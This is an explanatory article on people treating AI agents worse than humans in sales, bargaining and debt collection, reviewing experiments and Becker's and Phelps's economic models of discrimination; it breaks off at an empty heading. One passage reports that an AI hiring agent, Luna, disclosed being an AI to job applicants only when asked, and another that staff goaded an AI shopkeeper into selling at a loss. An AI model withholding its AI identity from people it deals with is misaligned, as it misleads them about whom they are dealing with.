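# Human bias against AI agents in markets and services

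## What it means to treat an AI agent worse than a person

Human bias against AI agents is people's tendency to give an AI agent worse terms than they would give a person who did the same thing. An AI agent here means software that carries out a task for somebody and has some freedom in how to do it. The bias matters wherever such software deals with other people, such as when it sells, bargains, collects debts or answers complaints. Economists have long studied discrimination among people, and many of their tools also apply to bias against AI agents.

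In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive the same tightly structured sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when customers did not know what it was, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the call began by disclosing the chatbot. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

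The chatbot in this experiment was an *AI counterpart*, an AI agent on the other side of a deal, a bargain or a service, rather than a tool or adviser that a person consults. The firm that wanted the sales was its *principal*, the person or firm that an agent acts for and that gains or loses by its results. The lost sales were an *AI penalty*, the part of a counterpart's worse outcome that comes from people believing it is an AI. Many papers use the term "machine penalty" instead, which *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) takes from the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues.

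A penalty in this sense may explain only part of a gap in results. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human debt collectors at a Chinese online lender and found that the AI collected less money. Some of that shortfall may be a penalty, since borrowers could easily hear that the voice was synthetic. But the software also sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, while the human callers could depart from theirs. A person who had to work that way would presumably have collected less too.

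At the other extreme, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment with no AI in it. Its 2,234 human players bargained over points in groups of three, and each saw a label, Human or AI, for each opponent. No player knew which label the others saw for them. In groups that mixed the labels, players who appeared as AI earned about 18% less per round. Because only the labels set these players apart, the whole difference is a penalty for being seen as AI.

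The principal matters because software loses nothing when a customer hangs up on it. Some laboratory studies leave the principal out. In one condition of *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants bargained with an AI over points, knowing that its share would count towards nobody's payment. A low offer to such an opponent is not obviously unfair to anyone. In other studies, a real person, the *human beneficiary*, receives what the AI earns, so a low offer harms that person.

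### Where agents already act as counterparts

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial with 14.8 million visitors in which AI sales agents, labelled as AI, worked on 100 live shopping, travel and service websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum writes for the company that makes one of the agents. On 20 sites that also had staff on live chat, 11.26% of visitors who engaged with the company's agent bought, booked or left a qualified enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with a human.

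The website results conflict less with those of the 2019 sales calls than they seem to. The website figures cover only visitors who chatted with the agent, so they leave out anyone who saw the word "AI" and ignored the chat window. Also, no visitors dealt with the same agent without the disclosure, so the figures can't show whether disclosure carried a penalty.

Agents have also begun to hire people. Andon Labs sets up small businesses for AI agents to run, including a shop in San Francisco and a café. Fortune (2026) reported that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, and that the shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers. Luna told applicants that it was an AI if they asked, but Good Morning America quoted the company as saying that the agent "didn't always lead with it". Some applicants may therefore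 have treated Luna as they would a person, since people can penalize an AI for being one only if they know or suspect that it is.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper that sold snacks and trinkets to the company's staff in San Francisco, New York and London. The staff pressed it for discounts, and early on they goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Few of them would have tried this on a human cashier, though they might also have taken advantage of a cashier who gave in so easily. Larger firms use agents for routine bargaining. Fu and colleagues list Walmart chatbots that negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, a bot at the fashion retailer ASOS that bargains with customers, and an agent for deals between buyers and sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand market.

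### The games behind the evidence

Firms seldom run their agents in ways that isolate the effect of the AI label, so much of the evidence comes from small games that people play for real money, four of which recur. The sums for the ultimatum, trust and prisoner's dilemma games come from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), in which ChatGPT decided for a real person in all three games.

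- In the ultimatum game one player proposes how to split ten units of money and the other accepts or rejects. Acceptance makes the split final, and rejection leaves both with nothing.
- In the trust game the first player decides whether to send two units to the second, and the experimenter triples them on the way. The second player then decides how much of the six to send back, if any.
- In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect, and receive five units each if both cooperate and three each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator takes eight and leaves the other one, so defecting always pays the individual better even though mutual defection leaves both worse off.
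- In divide-the-pot bargaining three players propose ways to share a common pot, and any two who settle on the same division can make it final. They may include the third player or leave that player with nothing.

Godazgar and colleagues used a ten-round bargaining game in which three players divided a pot of twelve points. To close a deal, two players had to hold the same division for ten seconds. The points lost value over time, so stalling left everyone with less. The third player makes the game useful because a person who wants a deal can turn down the AI and go elsewhere, as customers in a market usually can. With only two players, that person would have to deal with the AI.

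### The forms that worse treatment takes

The most direct way to treat an AI agent worse than a person is to refuse to deal with it. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier bargaining experiment by Erlei and others in which many people preferred a human opponent even when the choice cost them money. In the three-player game, when players who appeared as human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, they made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the opponent labelled human. A customer who demands a human is refusing to deal in a milder way, and firms plan for this. The sales agent that Tannenbaum tested was trained to hand a conversation to a member of staff on request and had a software tool for doing so.

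Hanging up is the most obvious way to treat an AI agent worse than a person, but the evidence that people do this is mixed. Borrowers in the debt-collection study were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on an AI than on a person. Their conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average, which may be because they were impatient or because the AI said less.

People who stay in the conversation may offer an AI less than they would offer a person. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, participants' opening offers averaged 41.7 out of 100 points to a human opponent and 38.2 to an AI, about 8% less. The gap was much larger in the three-player groups, where a human-labelled player who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 of the twelve points to the human and 2.4 to the AI, about 28% less. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a plausible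 reason for the larger gap is that players could give the other person the points they withheld from the AI.

People may also trust AI agents less. Dvorak and colleagues found that 74% of first players in the trust game sent their money when a human would decide how much to return, compared with 62% when ChatGPT would decide. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% with a human to 49% with ChatGPT. People may also be more likely to break promises to an AI. Choi and colleagues found that the share of borrowers who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower when an AI made the collection call instead of a person, and that those who did promise were less likely to keep the promise. The researchers suggest that people may not think they owe moral duties to machines.

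People don't treat AI agents worse in every setting. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the machine penalty as a recurrent finding but adds that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. In Anwar and Georgalos's repeated prisoner's dilemma, people who could chat with their partner before each round cooperated with an AI at least as much as with a human.

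### Advice and AI-made goods

Algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow a computer's advice or forecast, is one of two better-known findings that sound like the AI penalty but are different. A patient who ignores a diagnostic program is rejecting a tool she could use, and she suffers if she misjudges it, whereas a customer who snubs a sales bot imposes a loss on somebody else. The reasons for the two behaviours also differ. Anwar and Georgalos summarise a meta-analysis of 163 studies, by Qin and others, in which people favoured an AI over a human only where they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Capability is a good reason to take a machine's advice but a poor reason to be generous to it in bargaining, where capability if anything makes it a harder opponent.

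People's respect for an algorithm's judgement can even help it in a negotiation. Fu and colleagues describe a study by Shen and Jin in which people in consumer negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less against an algorithm than against a human, because they thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed.

The other finding concerns things that an AI has made. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which members of journal editorial boards could not tell which essays in their own field an AI had written, yet gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI work. They were judging a product, whose seller may be a person, just as an AI shopkeeper may sell socks that people knitted. The distinction is less clear when the product is conversation. Anwar and Georgalos mention evidence that a reply that makes people feel heard loses part of its effect once they learn that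 an AI wrote it, which could count as a judgement of either the reply or the AI.

### Disliking an agent and expecting little of it

A supplier might quote a purchasing bot a higher price than she would quote a purchasing manager. She may dislike dealing with software and charge a little extra for it, or she may have nothing against the bot but expect problems such as cancelled orders and misread clauses. Economists call it taste-based discrimination when the motive is dislike and statistical discrimination when it is a belief about performance. The higher quote looks the same in both cases, but a year of faultless orders would lead her to lower it only if she had expected problems.

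When people expect too little of an agent, a published record, a guarantee or an outside test can therefore correct them. If their low expectations are accurate, somebody has to build a better agent, which may be the case for the debt collector with its seven categories. If people dislike dealing with the agent, the principal can compensate them with a lower price or keep a human available for those who insist. A legislature could in principle forbid the unequal treatment, as it does among people, though a law requiring customers to be civil to chatbots would probably not be taken seriously. Dvorak and colleagues recommend independent, rigorous testing of algorithms to raise public trust, which would address low expectations but not dislike.

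As the sales calls show, it can be hard to tell whether people expect worse service from an AI agent or simply dislike dealing with one. Customers who were told they were talking to a bot thought it less knowledgeable. That expectation is doubtful, since the same bot had matched proficient sellers when customers did not know what it was. They also thought it less empathetic, which might be a prediction about how the call would go or might just express a dislike of talking to a machine.

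"Dislike" is an imprecise term here, because people can treat an AI agent worse than a person without disliking it. Anwar and Georgalos find that in games played once and without communication, players expect an AI to cooperate as often as a human would, but they cooperate less with the AI and feel less guilty about taking advantage of it. Low expectations cannot explain this. A person may like the AI that runs the office shop and still not care whether it loses money. When choosing a remedy, this indifference can be grouped with dislike, because a record of good performance will not cure it, although a reminder that the agent acts for a real person might.

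The same person can both trust an AI less than a human and care less about equality when dealing with it. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants in a study by Dvorak and colleagues rated the trustworthiness and cooperativeness of the AI at 2.08 and of humans at 2.25. They also rated their own concern for equality at 2.99 when an AI decided for the other person and 3.26 when the person decided. Results from the trust game support this. Second players decide how much to return as if the money had already arrived, so they have nothing left to predict. Yet they returned 2.35 units when an AI had decided to trust them and 2.55 when a human had, although the money went to a real person in both cases.

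## Economic models of discrimination applied to AI agents

Economists use one model for discrimination caused by dislike and another for discrimination caused by low expectations. The dislike model comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which studied unequal treatment in markets based on race, religion, sex, social class, personality and other non-monetary considerations. Becker wrote about discrimination against people, but the arithmetic applies equally when the disliked seller is software.

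In Becker's model a prejudiced customer behaves as if buying from the disliked group cost extra. Charles and Guryan (2011), in *Studying Discrimination*, describe the extra as a psychic price that the customer adds to the price in money. Becker's discrimination coefficient, written d, expresses it in dollars. Suppose a traveller can make the same booking through a human agent or an AI agent. A traveller with coefficient d picks the AI agent only if

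AI agent's price + d ≤ human agent's price.

If the human charges $50 and the traveller's d is $5, the AI agent has to charge $45 or less.

### The buyer who sets the price

The table lists six travellers who each need one booking, in a market where human agents charge $50.

| Buyer | Coefficient d | Most the buyer will pay an AI agent | Bookings AI agents can sell at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
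| Ann | $0 | $50 | 2 |
| Bob | $0 | $50 | 2 |
| Carol | $2 | $48 | 3 |
| Dan | $5 | $45 | 4 |
| Eve | $9 | $41 | 5 |
| Frank | $20 | $30 | 6 |

Suppose the AI agents have room for four bookings. To fill them, they can charge at most $45, because Dan would go to a human at any higher price. Ann and Bob would have paid $50, but they also pay $45 because the agents post one price for everybody. Dan is the marginal buyer, the one only just willing to deal with an AI agent, so his $5 coefficient sets the gap between the human and AI prices. Frank's strong dislike and the average coefficient of $6 don't affect it. If the AI agents had room for only two bookings, they would sell to Ann and Bob at $50, and there would be no gap even though four of the six buyers would rather avoid AI agents.

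Charles and Guryan argue that when a racial minority is small, the market steers its members away from the most prejudiced people, so only milder prejudice affects what they earn. They tested this on American wages. According to Chicago Booth's *Minding the Racial Wage Gap*, the data matched Becker's predictions, and prejudice accounted for about a quarter of the gap between black and white workers. It follows that how much bias lowers the price an AI agent can charge depends on whether AI agents need the business of people who prefer humans. A survey in which most people say they would rather deal with a human is therefore a poor guide to that price difference.

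The number of workers in a minority group is roughly fixed in the short run, but a firm can run more copies of an AI agent whenever that is profitable. Say an AI agent can handle a booking for $40. Competing firms will add agents until the price falls to $40, and the price gap will be $10, the difference in cost. The travellers' coefficients no longer affect the gap. They only determine who buys from whom, so everyone except Frank uses an AI agent. Where agents are cheap to copy, dislike of them should therefore reduce their sales much more than their prices.

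Many agents can't offer a discount because the firm has fixed the price in advance. At equal prices, a traveller with a discrimination coefficient of one cent chooses the human every time. Lang, Manove and Dickens (2004), in *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, found something similar in a model where firms advertise a wage and then choose among the applicants. An employer can choose between two equally good candidates on any ground, so a mild preference can produce large disparities. So when disclosure eliminates most of a chatbot's sales, as it did in the 2019 sales calls, the customers may have disliked the chatbot only slightly.

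### Why competition removes some discrimination and leaves the rest

In Becker's model, prejudice reduces an employer's profits. She pays a higher wage to hire from the group she prefers, while an unprejudiced rival hires equally good workers for less. The economist Kenneth Arrow added in 1973 that the wage gap disappears in the long run if enough such rivals enter or expand. Charles and Guryan note that the gap can survive in some cases, such as when employers favour their own group instead of disliking another, or when workers have to search for jobs. But the general tendency should hold for AI agents too. A manager who dislikes AI agents and staffs a call centre with people at twice the cost will have trouble keeping up with a competitor who is willing to use them.

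Competition does not drive out what economists call customer discrimination, because firms can profit from customers' prejudices even if they have none of their own. If a traveller will pay $10 more to deal with a human, a firm can make money by supplying one. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* gives this as a reason why Becker did not expect competition to end discrimination completely. Holzer and Ihlanfeldt (1997), in *Customer Discrimination and Employment Outcomes for Minority Workers*, surveyed more than 3,000 employers in four American cities and found that the racial mix of a firm's customers had a sizeable effect on whom it hired, particularly for jobs that involved meeting those customers. The equivalent for AI would be an insurer that uses AI agents to process claims but keeps people on the phones.

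The best measurement of customer discrimination comes from an online travel agency in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Customer Discrimination in the Workplace*, Kelley, Lane and colleagues (2023) studied more than 2,000 customers who chatted with one of six female sales agents between January and October 2019. Every day a program drew a new first name for each agent, male or female with equal probability, which customers saw at the top of the chat window. A browser plug-in hid the name from the agent, even when a customer typed it, so she could behave differently on her "male" days only in response to how customers treated her.

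Under a male name, 7.6% of chats led to a purchase within 48 hours. Using a female name cut that rate by half, or 3.8 percentage points, and cut the total value of purchases by 60%. Customers needed more messages before they replied to a "woman", and they were less likely to go from asking about a price or a hotel to booking. They did not haggle more or harass her more. Mostly they lost interest, roughly as customers in the sales calls did once they knew the caller was a chatbot.

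Kelley and colleagues also found that the company's male and female agents sold about equally well in ordinary chats outside the experiment. If the women matched the men's sales despite a penalty from customers, they were probably the better sellers. Kelley and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since the ordinary chats differ from those in the experiment. A firm that judges AI agents by their sales could miss customers' bias in the same way. In the website trial described earlier, labelled AI agents and human staff converted almost the same share of the visitors who engaged with them. Visitors may not have minded the label, or they may have minded it but the AI agents were good enough to make up for it.

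Kelley and colleagues add that competition will not remove customer discrimination, whether it comes from taste or from beliefs. That seems right for taste but less certain for beliefs, because a firm whose agents are better than customers think can profit by proving it, for example by offering a refund for any booking that goes wrong.

### What a buyer expects of an agent

Edmund Phelps published the standard model of statistical discrimination in 1972, and nobody in it dislikes anybody. An employer wants the best worker for the money but can't observe quality directly. What she has is a signal about the individual, such as a test score, and some knowledge of how the individual's group performs on average. As Charles and Guryan set it out, her best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

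expected quality = γ × signal + (1 − γ) × group mean.

The signal equals true quality plus a random error. Its reliability, γ (gamma), is the variance of true quality within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. An employer can ignore the group when the signal is perfect (γ = 1) and can only go by the group when it is worthless (γ = 0).

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle complaints and measures quality by how many complaints out of a hundred the agent resolves. Human agents resolve 70 on average and AI agents 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The retailer gives each candidate a short trial, whose error also has a standard deviation of 10, so γ, the weight she puts on the trial score, is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5. One AI agent's true quality is 80, and it scores 80 in the trial. The retailer expects it to resolve 0.5 × 80 +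 0.5 × 60 = 70 complaints. She expects a human with the same score to resolve 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 = 75. If a resolved complaint is worth a dollar to her, she will pay at most $70 per hundred complaints for the AI agent, which is worth $80, and at most $75 for the human.

The retailer's estimate is correct, because the AI agents that score 80 have a true average of 70. Many of them were lucky in the trial. On average, AI agents get what they are worth, but good ones get less than that because their group is weak. A better trial helps the good ones. If it raises γ to 0.9, the retailer expects 78 from the AI agent and 79 from the human.

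Good AI agents can lose out even when AI agents and humans are equally good on average. Suppose both groups average 70, but γ is 0.8 for humans and 0.5 for AI agents because the retailer finds a chatbot's performance harder to read. A score of 80 leads her to expect 78 from a human and 75 from an AI agent, while a score of 60 leads her to expect 62 from the human and 65 from the AI agent. The less reliable signal makes her underrate good agents and overrate bad ones. Signals aren't obviously less reliable for AI agents, though. Fluent replies are weak evidence of competence, but a firm can test an AI agent on thousands of old complaints overnight, which it can't do with a job applicant.

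### True beliefs, false beliefs and dislike

In the retailer example, AI agents did resolve fewer complaints. If they had averaged 70 and the retailer had still believed 60, she would have used the same formula with a wrong number. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) argues that economists have mostly overlooked this possibility. It reviews 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether the discrimination came from taste or from beliefs, but fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were true. False beliefs can come from stereotypes or from lack of information, and someone who last tried a chatbot several years ago could easily have both.

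Researchers usually infer taste-based discrimination, or dislike of a group, when people treat one group worse than another that performs equally well. Bohren and colleagues ran an experiment to show how this inference goes wrong. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 people, acting as employers, read short profiles of these workers and said how much they would pay to hire each one, knowing that they would earn a cent for every question the worker had answered correctly. The employers offered Indian workers 32.85 cents on average and American workers 30.71 cents.

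An earlier version of Bohren and colleagues' paper reports that the Indians averaged 36.58 correct answers and the Americans 37.14. When the researchers asked the employers what scores they expected, the employers thought the Indians had done much better. This mistake largely explains the low offers to Americans, which the usual comparison would attribute to dislike of Americans. Once the researchers accounted for the mistake, any remaining dislike was of Indians.

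Researchers can separate the motives by asking people what they expect, or by telling them the truth and seeing whether they change their behaviour, as people with honest but false beliefs should. Once the employers knew each group's real average, their offers to Americans improved relative to their offers to Indians, but their offers to women got worse relative to their offers to men, because women had scored about three points lower and the employers had underestimated the difference. Accurate information can therefore increase discrimination. If an AI agent is worse than its customers suppose, publishing its record will widen the gap between how they treat it and how they treat humans.

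Bohren and colleagues also show that a researcher can isolate dislike without asking about beliefs, by varying how many signals of the same kind people see. For example, after one trial, two retailers might both require a score of 74 from a human agent and 84 from an AI agent, but for different reasons. The doubtful retailer hires any agent she expects to resolve at least 72 complaints, but thinks AI agents average 60 and humans 70. The hostile retailer thinks both groups average 70, but requires an expected 72 from a human and 77 from an AI agent. The next table gives the average score each would require after more trials, with γ at 0.5 for a single trial.

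| Trials seen | Human agent, either retailer | AI agent, doubtful retailer | AI agent, hostile retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74 | 84 | 84 |
| Two | 73 | 78 | 80.5 |
| Very many | 72 | 72 | 77 |

With enough evidence, the doubtful retailer treats the two kinds of agent alike, while the hostile one still wants five extra points from the AI. The method can't show whether the doubtful retailer was right about the average, which requires data on how AI agents perform. It also works only if the extra signals are of the same kind, because a retailer who sees a trial and then a certificate may think the certificate means less for software than for a person.

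The travel-agency chats allow a rough version of this test, because customers who talked for longer had more information to judge the agent by. A female name cut purchases by 39% in the shortest third of conversations and by 53% in the longest third. Kelley and colleagues take this as some evidence of taste-based discrimination. The evidence is weak because customers chose how long to talk.

### Where the models fit AI agents badly

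Becker's coefficient is the amount a person would pay to avoid dealing with someone, so it doesn't capture indifference to how an AI agent fares. An indifferent person may even prefer to deal with the agent, which would make her coefficient negative, because she can bargain hard with software without feeling guilty. In a market with both human and AI sellers, AI agents could lose customers who dislike machines and attract those who like to haggle. Becker's model therefore suits sales and service, where the main choice is whether to deal at all. In bargaining, how much people care about the other side's share matters more.

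A person's discrimination coefficient may also depend on what the agent does. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) had 500 people divide resources between themselves and agents, some human and some AI, that had supposedly estimated the number of dots in a picture. The division depended more on whether the agent's estimate agreed with the participant's than on whether the agent was human. The setting was very artificial, but the result suggests that some apparent dislike of AI might be dislike of being contradicted.

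The models also need to specify who bears the loss. In Becker's labour market, the disliked worker earns less, but an AI agent's losses fall on its principal, who may be a large bank or a woman selling second-hand coats. Unlike a worker who faces racial prejudice, the principal can avoid this prejudice by hiring a human, so the loss on each sale cannot exceed the extra cost of a human agent. That limit may reassure the bank, but the coat seller probably uses an AI agent because she can't afford staff, so the limit is too high to help her much.

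An agent can also protect its principal from discrimination. *Private Again* (2026) argues that sellers need data about an identifiable buyer to set prices by postcode or steer shoppers by their browsing history, and that they lose this data when the buyer sends an AI agent. The paper probably overstates the protection, since most purchases need a delivery address at some point. Still, a shopper who would be charged more because of their postcode might gain from using an agent, even if sellers treat agents a little worse than people.

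In Phelps's model the members of a group differ from one another, whereas two copies of the same AI model with the same instructions and tools perform almost identically. The variance of true quality within such a group is close to zero, and so is γ. A buyer should therefore give little weight to one copy's performance in a single trial and rely on the combined record of all the copies. Judging a person this way would be unfair, but it is sensible here. But it works only if the buyer has the right group in mind. The record of one company's booking agent is weak evidence about another company's, and the same underlying model can do well in one job and badly in another because a firm has restricted it to a rigid script. Many customers presumably group all agents together as "AI" and hold the failures of unrelated agents against a good one.

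Developers can also raise the average quality of AI agents quickly, so a belief about them that was accurate last year may be wrong today. This seldom happens with groups of people. How hard developers try will depend on what buyers can observe. Charles and Guryan summarise a 1983 model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers whose ability is hard for employers to see have less reason to improve it, because employers will pay them much the same anyway. Low expectations of AI agents can sustain themselves in a similar way. Firms that expect customers to hang up on an AI agent buy a cheap one, and customers learn that AI agents are poor. Kevin Lang and Michael Manove reached the opposite result in 2009 by assuming that employers can see some investments, such as schooling, which gives workers who are hard to judge more reason to invest in it. By the same reasoning, AI developers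 would put their effort into published test results and outside audits. Which model fits better depends on whether customers look at this evidence, and people who have just picked up the phone don't look at it.

### Whether a preference for humans deserves respect

Some people might still prefer to deal with a human even after careful tests remove every false belief about AI agents. Economists who study discrimination usually treat such a preference as a problem. In other work, economists tend to take people's tastes as given and ask how well the market satisfies them.

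The case for correcting the preference starts from the harm to others. A seller who loses customers because she uses an AI agent has done nothing wrong, and her goods are no worse. The law generally does not accept customers' tastes as an excuse for discrimination. Kelley and colleagues point out that American employment law lets firms consider a worker's sex only in very narrow circumstances. How common the taste is makes no difference. In *Discrimination Preferences*, Gagnon and Nosenzo had more than 3,500 people from representative British samples make decisions that affected workers' pay. Most preferred to discriminate in at least one way on grounds of ethnicity, gender or LGBTQ+ status, yet few people would conclude that markets ought to serve those preferences.

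*Customer Discrimination in the Workplace* (2023), a summary of the travel-agency experiment from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, suggests reducing discrimination by changing customers' norms or removing agents' names from the chat window. Norms about AI agents are new and may be easier to change than norms about women. Removing the AI label is harder to defend, because customers may have a right to know whether they are talking to a person.

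Those who think markets should be free to serve customers' preference for humans over AI agents reject the comparison with race and sex discrimination. They argue that such discrimination is wrong because it demeans people and shuts them out of jobs and housing for something they did not choose. An AI agent, as far as anyone knows, can't be demeaned, and its principal chose to use it. This argument would be weaker if AI agents turned out to have interests of their own. A second argument, which doesn't depend on that, is that human contact can be part of what a customer is buying. A widower who books his holidays by phone may enjoy the chat as much as the holiday. If he pays extra for it, he is no more prejudiced than someone who pays extra for a hand-knitted sweater, and his preference also provides somebody with a job.

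Much of the disagreement is about whether a human gives the customer anything that an AI agent does not. The widower gets company, but it is harder to see what the customers in the sales calls would have gained from a human, since the chatbot made the same tightly structured call. Still, people are entitled to preferences they can't explain, and they don't need to explain them to choose between human and AI agents offered at different prices.

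The preference most deserves respect when the person who holds it also pays for it, as Frank does with his $50 booking, and deserves much less when somebody else pays. A borrower who breaks a promise to repay because he made it to a machine isn't buying human contact, and the lender bears the loss. Respect for people's tastes also doesn't protect a preference that rests on a mistake. A traveller who insists on a human only because she wrongly thinks an AI agent will lose her booking wants a reliable booking rather than human contact.

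## Experiments that change only the label "human" or "AI"

A traveller who prefers a human agent to a clumsy chatbot may object only to the clumsiness. To find out whether people also penalize an agent for being an AI, researchers keep its behaviour the same and change only whether people believe it is a human or an AI, much as the travel-agency experiment did with male and female names. If researchers assign the labels at random and nothing else differs, any difference in how people treat the agent is a response to the label.

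Researchers can hold behaviour constant in several ways. They can have humans play every part and label some of them AI. They can write one program and introduce it to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. Or they can ask participants to commit to a choice before the other side has done anything, so that its behaviour can't influence them.

### Bargaining in groups of three

Godazgar and colleagues had humans play every part. They formed 776 groups from an online panel in the United States, and each group kept the same members and labels for ten rounds. Players could communicate only by choosing splits on a grid, so nobody could reveal in conversation that they were human. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and nothing two minutes later, and each player's bonus came from one round drawn at random.

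In the groups that mixed the labels, human-labelled players earned £0.879 per round on average and AI-labelled players £0.725, which is the 18% gap mentioned earlier. The gap showed little sign of changing over the ten rounds. The difference of £0.154 equals 0.44 standard deviations, which is moderate relative to how much players' earnings varied. The gap was £0.223 in groups with one AI-labelled player and £0.117 in groups with two.

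An AI-labelled player could lose money by being left out of the final deal or by getting a smaller share of it. AI-labelled players were in the deal in 83.5% of rounds and human-labelled players in 88.2%. When they were in it, AI-labelled players received £0.873 on average and human-labelled players £0.996. Godazgar and colleagues split the gap by valuing the difference in inclusion at the average payoff, and the difference in payoffs at the average rate of inclusion:

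exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × (0.996 + 0.873) / 2 = £0.044, or 29%

worse terms: (0.996 − 0.873) × (0.882 + 0.835) / 2 = £0.106, or 71%

The two parts add up to £0.150 rather than £0.154 because this calculation weights every round equally, not every player. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues found that women earned less than men mainly because the other players left them out of the deal, whereas AI-labelled players were mostly included but got a poor share. A firm that judged its bargaining agent by how many deals it closed would therefore miss most of this kind of loss.

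Even when all three players joined the deal, AI-labelled players in mixed groups earned £0.117 less than human-labelled players. These unanimous deals made up 57.8% of all deals. Slowness to accept does not seem to explain the gap. The last player to accept a split got about 2.6 points fewer than the first, but AI-labelled players were no more likely than others to be last, and they got about half a point less than human-labelled players who joined at the same stage.

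Players showed bias in their opening offers, before any bargaining. As described earlier, human-labelled players offered less to an AI than to a human. AI-labelled players, who did not know they appeared to others as AIs, did much the same. When they faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the human 3.2 points and the AI 2.6. Across all players, the difference averaged about 0.8 points when a player faced one opponent of each kind, and about 0.5 points between players who faced two humans and players who faced two AIs. Younger players showed more bias. Those under 30 offered humans 0.86 points more than AIs, and those aged 50 or over offered 0.47 more. Godazgar and colleagues had not planned the comparison by age, but the difference held up after they corrected for the number of such comparisons they made.

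The researchers had also predicted that players would exploit AI partners by keeping more for themselves in two-player deals. Players kept an average of 5.37 points with an AI-labelled partner and 5.26 with a human-labelled one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The difference in points would have been statistically significant under the more lenient one-sided test that the researchers had preregistered, but the difference in money would not, and they report the prediction as unsupported. The comparison includes only completed deals, so it would miss any greedy proposal that an AI-labelled player rejected.

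Half of the participants read that their group might include AI agents trained on human play. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. Godazgar and colleagues expected a smaller gap in the second case, because a low offer would then hurt a person. The gap was £0.160 for independent agents and £0.148 for delegates. The estimate of the change is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval includes a reduction of about half. Still, someone who delegates can't count on better treatment just because the other side knows that the agent acts for a person. Many of the players might one day delegate too, since they averaged 4.1 on a six-point scale of agreement when asked whether they would delegate future negotiations to an AI.

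### Partners who may be using ChatGPT

Dvorak and colleagues had 2,905 participants, who roughly matched the British population in age, gender and education, play five games in pairs. ChatGPT could decide for one member of each pair. The other member made two choices in advance, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. Participants saw no results between games, so ChatGPT's play could not affect how they treated it. Unlike the bargaining study, this one involved real AI decisions.

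People were less generous or less cooperative towards ChatGPT in every game. Besides the drops in trust and cooperation described earlier, offers in the ultimatum game fell from 4.81 units out of ten to 4.53, or about 6%. In the stag hunt, where two players who cooperate get eight units each but a lone cooperator gets only one, cooperation fell from 76% to 70%. Most of the gaps in the five games are between about 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations, well below the 0.44 in group bargaining.

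In the fifth game, both players picked one of five planets and earned five units each if they matched and two each if they didn't. With a human partner, 69% chose Earth, the most popular answer, compared with 60% with ChatGPT. Participants were presumably less sure what ChatGPT would pick. Selfishness can't explain the drop, because both players lose the same amount when they fail to match. Participants had good reason to be unsure, since ChatGPT seldom picked Earth. They had less reason for caution in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated.

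Dvorak and colleagues combined each person's decisions into an index, on which higher scores mean choices that tend to raise payoffs. When chance determined whether ChatGPT took over for the partner, the index averaged 0.69 towards humans and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. When the partner had chosen whether to delegate, the averages were 0.71 and 0.63. Despite the wider gap, people were not reliably less generous to ChatGPT after a deliberate delegation than after a random one. They also still treated ChatGPT worse than a person when its decisions were tailored to the participant it replaced. That participant had answered seven questions about their own character, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency.

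In another version, participants made a single choice without knowing whether the partner or ChatGPT would decide. They expected others to delegate often, and in fact people delegated 41% of their decisions. If participants had weighted the two possibilities by those odds, the index would have been about 0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 = 0.68. It was 0.71, the same as towards a partner who was certainly human. People seem to treat a partner who might be an AI as if it were human, which would mean that a customer who suspects a bot treats it better than one who has been told. However, the difference could also come from the layout, because participants who made two choices side by side may have taken that as a hint that the choices ought to differ.

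Without the label, people could rarely have told whether a human or an AI was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 other people pairs of decisions, one made by a human and one by ChatGPT, and paid them for identifying ChatGPT's. They did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma (56% correct). ChatGPT wrote like an economist, so they did better in most of the games when they could also read the reasons given for each decision.

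### Groups and tasks where the label hardly mattered

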